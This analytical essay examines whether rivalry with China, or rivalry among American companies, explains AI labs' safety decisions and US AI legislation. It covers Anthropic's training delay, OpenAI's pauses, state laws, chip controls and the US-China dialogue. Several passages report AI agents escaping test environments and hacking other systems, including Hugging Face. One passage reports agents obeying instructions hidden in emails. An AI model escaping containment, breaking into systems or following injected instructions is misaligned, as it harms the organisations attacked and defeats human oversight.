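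Anthropic made the change in the same week that it accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude, but the reason it gave applies just as well to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Even without Chinese companies, Anthropic would have faced American competitors only a few months ahead or behind, and Kaplan's argument would still have applied. If its only rivals had been Chinese, the closest would have been 6 to 12 months behind, leaving room for a pause of several months. American rivalry was therefore enough to explain the change, while Chinese rivalry explains only why Anthropic wouldn't promise to stop for a year or more.

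Amodei's later writing supports this division. In November 2026 he rejected a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also called the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He cites China as a reason not to stop altogether, but that doesn't settle whether a company should test its next model for one week or six.

Anthropic has also had a financial reason to stay ahead. Amadori and colleagues quote an early pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Investors who believed this would have wanted Anthropic to beat OpenAI at least as much as they wanted it to beat DeepSeek.

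Domestic competition can also make companies more careful. Amodei writes that whenever a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the person to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually take an interest in the practice after a few such messages. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they think it helps them get hired. A Chinese company that hires mostly in China would face much less of this pressure, though it might copy a practice for other reasons.

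### OpenAI's pauses after Kimi K3

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 offers a second test. If Chinese progress makes laboratories reckless, they should have acted recklessly in the weeks that followed.

Axios reports that OpenAI instead paused reinforcement-learning training for deployment for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold and suspended many projects involving Astra until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim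 that this came "at a real competitive cost".

These pauses show that an alarming accident can outweigh pressure from both American and Chinese rivals, at least for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence of how OpenAI behaves when nothing has gone wrong. They may also have been narrower than the halt that the 2025 framework required for a Critical model. OpenAI disclosed in August that it was pausing some work because of Astra's possible hacking skills, and on 1 September it publicly described the safeguards for releasing the model.

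OpenAI now wants every frontier laboratory to accept shared limits on how far AI may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step. It argues that cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats commercial and national competition as separate matters, a distinction most executives don't make. But Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit or any penalty for a company that ignores the limits. The proposal also doesn't name which competitor OpenAI fears would ignore them.

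### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of restraint because no accident forced it. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model follows its developers' intentions. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would postpone training further if necessary. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment projects.

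Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and his own estimates show against whom. Six weeks is about 1.4 months. As a share of a lead of *L* months, the delay is

$$\frac{1.4}{L}$$

| Rival | Lead | Share the delay would use up |
|---|---|---|
| American, if "a few months" means three | 3 months | 46% |
| Chinese, at the lower end | 6 months | 23% |
| Chinese, at the upper end | 12 months | 12% |

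A delay that could use up almost half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would use up a quarter or less of its lead over China. If worry about China had been the main thing stopping Anthropic from being careful, it could have accepted a delay like this long ago.

A six-week delay probably means much less than the six weeks of lost progress that this calculation assumes. Lifland, using the AI Futures Project's model, forecasts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and what it learns can improve the next model when training begins. Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day waiting period to matter more, if the company keeps it up. His group wants a much longer slowdown, which gives it some reason to call this one small, but it also praised the waiting period.

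On these figures, Anthropic loses 2 or 3 percent of a three-month lead because of the delay. This shows that Anthropic will accept a public delay and some inconvenience, but it is weak evidence that the company would give up a large part of its lead to any rival.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had sacrificed anything. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that the company might have finished pretraining some models and be using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The transfer of 100 staff is harder to dismiss, because they had been working on the next advance. The evaluators inside the company should also be able to check the transfer easily.

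According to Amodei, Anthropic is holding back new frontier models from the general public until its filters against misuse improve. It loses customers and revenue by doing so, and American competitors can pick these up at once. But the pause may help Anthropic against China, because Chinese companies can't distil a model they can't query. Fear of China is therefore little reason to expect hurried releases from a company that believes Chinese progress depends on copying.

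Investors didn't prevent the delay either. Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when a newly listed company might be expected to avoid bad news. But it had already raised the money, and its founders control most shareholder votes, so this was a fairly weak test of investor pressure.

Another commenter on the post, Roger Dearnaley, gave China a large role. He thinks that better defences against distillation have caused Chinese companies to fall behind, so American companies feel freer to slow down. This fits the reported delay of Z.AI's next model. If he is right, Chinese pressure had been holding safety back until the autumn. But Dearnaley adds that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems, so Anthropic could pause without falling behind its American rivals. The timing fits this domestic explanation equally well. So does the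 new scaling policy, under which Anthropic would consider a delay when it was ahead, since Karpf had described the company as winning in September.

### Records that could separate the causes

Laboratories have most of the evidence that would settle these cases. Their release calendars, testing logs and minutes of decisions would show whether a Chinese or an American model had prompted a change. Even employees may not know which it was. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

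| Case | Useful record | Sign of pressure from China | Sign of pressure from American rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases after R1 | OpenAI's planned launch dates on 19 and 31 January 2025 | Several dates move forward within days of R1 | Dates move around Google's and Anthropic's launches |
| Testing time | Days of testing for each model since GPT-4 | A sharp fall in early 2025 and a recovery later that year | A fall from 2023 onwards, with the shortest tests before rivals' launches |
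| OpenAI's competitor clause | The notice that OpenAI must publish if it uses the clause | A Chinese open-weight model as the comparison | An American model as the comparison |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Drafts of version 3 and notes for its board | Objections that remain even if all American companies agree to pause | Objections that disappear if they all agree |
| Anthropic's training delay | Use of chips and staff from November to January | Estimates of a growing lead over China before the decision | Estimates of OpenAI's lost time before the decision |

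The testing figures would be the easiest to publish, because the number of days a team spent on a test reveals almost nothing about how to train a model. They would also cover enough releases to compare Chinese and American advances properly, which single decisions can't do. Evaluators who already work inside Anthropic could collect its figures.

A rule that imposed the same minimum testing time on every American laboratory would provide even better evidence of whether they take more risk because of China. It would remove most of the advantage one American company gains over another by testing less, while leaving Chinese competition unchanged. If the companies then tested for longer without much complaint, it would mean they had mainly been worried about each other. If they still pressed for exemptions whenever a strong Chinese model appeared, competition with China would deserve more of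 the blame than the present evidence supports.

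## Whether rivalry with China has weakened American rules

A law could make every American AI laboratory take precautions that none wants to take alone. Since 2024, opponents have warned that such laws would help China overtake the United States. American governments have since rejected some proposed rules and passed others. Officials usually had several reasons for these decisions, so China may not have affected the outcome even when someone mentioned it.

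### California's veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks, be able to shut them down and, from 2026, pay for an outside audit every year. Brice (2024) writes in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill would in effect have set a national standard, because no federal law existed.

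OpenAI (2024) told state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, that clear federal rules would help America keep its advantage over "countries like China". The company mentioned China only once, and argued mainly that the federal government should handle national security and that engineers might leave California. The technology trade groups SIIA and CTA warned Governor Gavin Newsom in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security". Google, the open-source developer Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, according to Roll Call (2024). Representative Zoe Lofgren, a prominent critic, said in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats that she wanted federal rules based on empirical data.

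Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September and did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to harmless uses of a large model. He also rejected one of OpenAI's main arguments, that California had no role in regulating AI's effects on national security. He was worried about holding back innovation, and he may have had motives he did not state. But nothing in the public record suggests that rivalry with China decided the veto, and DeepSeek did not release R1 until almost four months later.

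### Washington takes up the argument

Lehane (2025), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, relied much more heavily on the argument about China the following March, when he advised the White House on its AI plan. He wrote that China would benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" if American states passed their own AI laws, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He wanted companies that joined a voluntary federal testing partnership to be protected from state rules on frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier.

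Fortune (2025) interpreted the message as a warning that China would take the lead if OpenAI didn't get its way. Other organisations wanted similar protection, and Just Security lists overriding state laws as a main theme of the advice the White House received.

On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race". He later asked how harmful it would be to require government approval of AI systems in advance, as he said Europe did. Sam Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". Axios (2025) noted that Altman had asked Congress to regulate AI two years earlier.

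Cruz's question made SB 1047 sound stricter than it was. He compared it to a vehicle-licensing office for AI models, but the bill would not have required anyone to get the state's permission before releasing a model. He also said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", when the legislature had passed it and the governor had vetoed it. Because Cruz had described a licensing system, Altman's answer is evidence that he opposed prior approval. Altman told the same hearing that he supported a risk-based approach and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

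The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, also wanted to beat China, but she thought technical standards would help. She reminded Cruz that the committee had approved seven AI bills the year before, including one on standards, and that Congress had passed none of them. Congress was therefore already failing to pass AI laws before opponents of regulation could cite R1, their best example.

### Overriding the states

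Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters had warned that without it America would lose the race to China. But the ban was a small part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which passed by 215 votes to 214, so it is hard to tell from the vote how many members found the warning persuasive. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it and would have voted no.

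The China argument failed its clearest test in Congress on 1 July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republicans who wanted to protect children and musicians from AI had joined Democrats in opposing the ban, and even Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it.

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* three weeks later. The plan presented AI as a contest for global dominance and told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Anthropic praised the plan's support for safety testing and for research into how models work internally, but wanted it to require more openness from developers. The company called a ten-year ban on state AI laws "too blunt an instrument".

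In September Cruz proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers apply for exemptions from federal regulations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* presents it as a way around outdated rules. In November Trump warned that China would easily catch up if America had fifty sets of state rules, and Republicans tried to put another ban on state rules into the annual defence bill but failed again.

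On 11 December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. The order could discourage states from passing laws but could not cancel them. Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote to his March advice that only Congress could override state laws.

### The White House accord

By September 2026 the pressure on Washington came mainly from accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that their models had escaped test environments and, in some cases, broken into other organisations' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

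On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
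2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that they disagreed about how much they had achieved. Dario Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who was again advising Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

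Trump told reporters that the AI race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". He also promised never to "stifle" a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and added that "we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The case for staying ahead is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety, but Trump treated the lead as a reason to leave things as they were.

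Trump had other reasons to prefer a voluntary deal. Spending on data centres was lifting the economy and the stock market five weeks before an election. AI executives and investors were among the largest donors to MAGA Inc., a political group that supports him, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given it $25 million. Trump also said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). He might well have refused to support a binding law even if China had been far behind.

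### Would fewer rules make America safer?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) accepts for the sake of argument that the US and China are competing, and asks whether dropping safety rules would help either of them. Critics of the China argument usually say instead that there is no race, or that the two countries should cooperate. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the policy of dropping safety rules the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three mistaken assumptions.

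The first is that speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri answers that AI advances spread within months, noting that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent over thirteen months. These percentages are a poor measure of how many months Chinese models are behind, but an American lead of four to eight months also supports Abiri's point.

The second assumption is that rules slow companies down. Abiri thinks clear rules can help them by reducing uncertainty, and cites environmental standards, which helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. The evidence for this is less direct, since much of the research concerns environmental regulation. One review that Abiri cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness, but a rule that delays a new model by months could hurt an AI company's competitiveness much more.

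The third assumption is that a country becomes more secure by moving faster without safeguards. Abiri expects it to become less secure, first through hacking and disinformation, then through AI that helps with biological weapons, and eventually through AI that nobody can control. If advances spread quickly, a careless American company also helps America's enemies get dangerous abilities sooner.

Abiri's first point weakens the case for speed, but if advances spread that quickly, American rules alone can't protect people for long. A law might keep an American model from helping to make a weapon, but a Chinese open-weight model could offer the same help six months later.

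OpenAI's Lehane (2025) gave the standard reply in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He wrote that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit if those laws burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulations had held back California's aerospace companies.

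How much this matters depends on the kind of rule. Suppose America's released models lead China's by *L*₀ months. A new law delays each release by *D* months while officials approve it, and paperwork takes up a share *c* of the companies' research effort. If China is unaffected, the lead after *t* years is

$$L(t) = L_0 - D - 12ct$$

In an invented example, an American lead of six months shrinks to 3.9 months after one year if companies face a two-month approval process and spend 1 percent of their effort on paperwork. Without the approval process, the lead is 5.9 months, so the paperwork alone reduces it by only about 0.1 months. Altman could therefore reasonably fear prior approval, but the same fear is a poor argument against a duty to publish safety plans. If Chinese companies learn from American releases, a delay would also slow them somewhat.

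The reply also leaves out the danger from American systems, such as the agents that hacked Hugging Face. A law that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google obeyed would still reduce the risk of another such accident. Some rules even protect the American lead. California, for example, now requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased model weights.

### The laws that passed anyway

In March, Lehane complained that some state bills copied European regulation. In an August letter, however, he asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with the federal government. By then, OpenAI seems to have objected more to duplicate rules than to strict ones. Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after the letter.

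The same governor vetoed an AI safety bill before R1 appeared and signed one after it. If fear of China had driven his decisions, one would expect the opposite order. The second bill, SB 53, was milder, which is probably the main reason he signed it.

New York followed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after Trump's order against state laws, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe what these laws require.

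| Measure | Status | Main duties | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed September 2024 | Safety tests, a way to shut models down | Every year from 2026 |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Not required |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Not required |
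| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to California's and New York's | Every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Internal controls, internal checks, board committee | Promised, with no penalty |

The veto of SB 1047 mostly delayed annual audits, which an Illinois law required two years later. None of these laws includes SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. New York's law also became weaker before it took effect, when Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the law closer to California's. Industry lobbying and the desire for consistent state laws explain those changes at least as well as rivalry with China does.

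Voters don't seem to have punished politicians for regulating AI. The November 2026 elections favoured groups that want stronger rules, which was consistent with the September poll. But the Straits Times reported before the elections that communities across the country opposed new data centres, partly because of their electricity use and its effect on bills. Such local concerns may have influenced the vote, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters accept the argument about China.

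### Where China may have tipped the balance

The rivalry with China most plausibly influenced the White House, where officials have used it to justify almost every decision on AI. But the dislike of regulation there came first. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, which it said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The order made developers report safety tests to the government. Trump repealed it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so alarm about R1 can't have been the reason.

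Chip exports help show whether officials were moved more by fear of China or by sympathy for the industry, because a government that mainly feared China would be reluctant to sell it chips. In July 2025, the same month it released the Action Plan, the administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. Anthropic objected that this would squander America's advantage. Nvidia argues that such sales help America win, and officials may have believed this, so the decision doesn't prove that they were insincere about competing with China. It does suggest that they found arguments about beating China most convincing when those arguments supported what a large company wanted.

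In at least one case, the rivalry may have preserved some government oversight. The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, and the institute could easily have disappeared along with Biden's order. Lehane suggested "reimagining" it as a federal body that would partner with the companies and also test foreign models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to assess Chinese AI as well as American. It still tests American models for dangerous abilities, and being able to measure China's progress probably helped it survive.

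## How China behaves, and whether it would slow down too

Lehane's warning that American rules would help China assumes that Chinese companies would not slow down too. Beijing has slowed them down before for political reasons. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, after regulators had approved it. Slowing down for safety would be a different decision, and there is only indirect evidence of whether China's leaders would make it.

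### What Beijing plans and pays for

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 has more concrete targets, which measure how widely AI is used. The State Council wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

The Chinese government has put more money into chips than into AI models. In May 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Its national AI fund, set up in January 2025, had 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Among private companies, Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The same month, Amazon told investors it expected to invest roughly $100 billion in 2025. If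 the Chinese government were set on reaching superintelligence first, it would probably be buying far more computing power, although a secret programme would not appear in published budgets.

The heads of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final aim was superintelligence that improves itself. His speech was partly advertising, since Alibaba sells the computing power this would require. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company was pursuing AGI and that its problem was the ban on chips, not money.

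China's leaders talk more about control. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't confidently step on the accelerator if the brakes don't work. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for early-warning and emergency systems. In Washington in September 2026, he said that AI must develop under human control, and *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that AI could threaten humanity. Xi gives up little by making such remarks, and in Chinese official language "controllable" AI also means AI that does not embarrass the Communist Party.

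### Safety rules and safety tests

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. American regulators cannot require this. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company must test its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse. Most of the 31 risks on the standard's list concern content, beginning with challenges to the socialist system. AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps to make biological weapons appears in the standard only as a longer-term concern, with no required test.

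These rules don't cover research or internal use, so they place no limit on what a company trains, and they don't apply to weights that foreigners download. To slow AI development, Beijing would have to extend them from release to training. But it already has the officials and the registration system, and companies are used to obeying.

On paper, officials have begun to take loss of control more seriously. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that AI might escape human control, but the framework is guidance and carries no penalties.

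Chinese AI companies publish little about their safety policies. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but in 2025 METR found twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a framework released in July 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy. The framework sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that should trigger precautions. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and self-copying, and reported that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one.

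The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, graded eight companies on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C-plus and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D or D-minus, as did Meta and xAI. The graders relied heavily on what companies publish, which favours those that publish more. Even so, the results suggest that the best American companies are about as far ahead of the worst American ones as they are of the Chinese ones.

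Tests of the models give firmer evidence. CAISI measured how readily DeepSeek's R1 complied with malicious requests and tested whether outsiders could hijack agents built on it, for example by hiding instructions in an email. On average, the DeepSeek agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. In DeepSeek's own tests, published with its *Nature* paper, R1 was about as safe as GPT-4o and safer with an external filter, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out.

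These results concern misuse, and much less is known about how Chinese laboratories handle their own agents. No Chinese laboratory appears to have reported an escape like those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, or to have announced a pause like OpenAI's. Chinese agents may have been less capable of escaping, or the companies may not have disclosed escapes.

### Beijing's own fear of spies

In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal China's progress in AI, or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage, as they believe it did when Canada arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou at American request in 2018. Those who travelled anyway had to report their plans before leaving and say afterwards whom they had met. DeepSeek's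 founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned down an invitation to that February's AI summit in Paris. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

China has reason to worry about American espionage. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers, and in 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the agency of attacking the centre that keeps the country's official time. American analysts now want more spying of this kind on AI. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies collect more on foreign AI development and learn to monitor other countries' computing power without their help. The CIA's briefings to American AI laboratories imply that it already collects a good deal.

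Beijing also worries that American chips are a security risk. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia said they could not, but members of Congress had just proposed that exported chips should be able to report their location.

The travel advice makes it harder for Americans to learn about Chinese safety work as well as Chinese secrets. The researchers who could best explain how DeepSeek tests its models are among those Beijing least wants meeting Americans. Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers in the United States also reduces this contact.

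### What chip controls do to the lead

The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls second-tier. He says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Chinese companies have ordered few of them because they are trying to build up their own chips. He thinks the companies are "probably many years behind" on these.

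Until November 2026, US export controls applied only when a chip crossed a border, so a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips abroad even if it could not import them. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

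The Business Times' sources said that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to at least double if it lost this access entirely. Suppose that a company is *L* months behind whenever it releases a model, and releases one every τ months. American models keep improving in the meantime, so the company is *L* + τ months behind just before its next release, and its average lag is

$$\bar{L} = L + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

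If the time between Moonshot's models (τ) rose from 6 to 12 months, its average lag would grow by three months even if each new model caught up as far as before. If each model instead improved on the last by only as much as before, Moonshot would advance at half its former speed and fall another six months behind every year. A result between these two seems most likely, because Moonshot would have more time to improve each model but less computing power to do it with.

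Moonshot may be an extreme case, because Alibaba and ByteDance have data centres of their own. The rule also requires licences, which the government can grant, and its effect depends on whether data centres can identify their customers. Companies that reached Claude through resellers might try to rent chips that way too.

Controls may also push Chinese companies to copy, because distillation and stolen algorithms both save computing power. The controls equally reward companies that invent their own efficient algorithms.

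The controls also help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers by keeping their strongest competitor partly out of the market. Beijing added to this effect in 2025 by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip, and Reuters reported that it had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Reuters also described a secret project in Shenzhen to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine with help from former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of such machines. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

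China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chip exports, so it would keep trying to make its own chips even if the United States dropped its controls. The controls have probably made that effort more urgent. They may therefore widen the US lead for several years but leave China a more independent competitor afterwards. That would also make an agreement to slow down harder to verify. Inspectors could count chips at the Taiwanese factories that make most of them now, but they would need Beijing's permission to count chips at Chinese factories.

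### Three summits and a hotline

The two countries had discussed AI risks before 2026. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. That November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume AI safety talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials argued the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That argument may have helped win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible.

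China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi's state visit followed that month. The two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and expected the exchange "in November".

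Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's red telephone, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had explained which incidents it was for. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) that by the middle of that month there was still no public word on who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. A hotline also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, argue for regular contact before an emergency.

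China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But days after Xi left, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety as he announced the voluntary accord with American companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

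In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would still exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He did not promise a slowdown (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention such an agreement. In that account, Xi asked for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump listed "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. Trump also used the summit to oppose global AI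 rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

It is unclear whether the two governments have held a session of the dialogue since September. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next session as due that month, and neither government appears to have announced one by early December. In the article, Abiri, the critic of deregulation, suggests that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

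The likely agenda for the US–China AI dialogue in November is modest and doesn't include slowing AI development. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described three tasks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* after talking to people close to the Chinese negotiators. The first is to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second is to settle which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. The third is to give other countries a voice.

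### Would Beijing agree to slow down?

The AI Futures Project expects a country that is behind to prefer an enforced tie to a loss. An agreement might also loosen the chip controls. Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not yet determined to race to superintelligence.

But the country that is behind would also want to catch up before accepting a freeze that kept it there permanently. Chinese companies gain users and prestige from cheap open models, which a joint limit would probably restrict.

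Neither government has tested the other with a specific offer. Xi has asked for coordination, Trump has resisted it, and China has not publicly proposed a concrete limit on training. China has therefore shown that it is willing to talk but revealed little about what it would give up.

### What each side could check

If both governments agreed to stop training more powerful models for six months, each would have help finding the other's large data centres from satellite images, electricity use and sales records. These would not show what the chips inside were doing.

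Finding that out requires help from inside. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, describes a way to do it:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that identifies the weights without revealing them.
2. The company keeps a record of each training run, including its data, code and intermediate weights.
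3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints. The company has to show which run produced each one, and a computer that both sides trust repeats a small part of that run to check.

If a share *f* of the chips has taken part in a forbidden run, the chance of finding at least one of them by checking *n* chips is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

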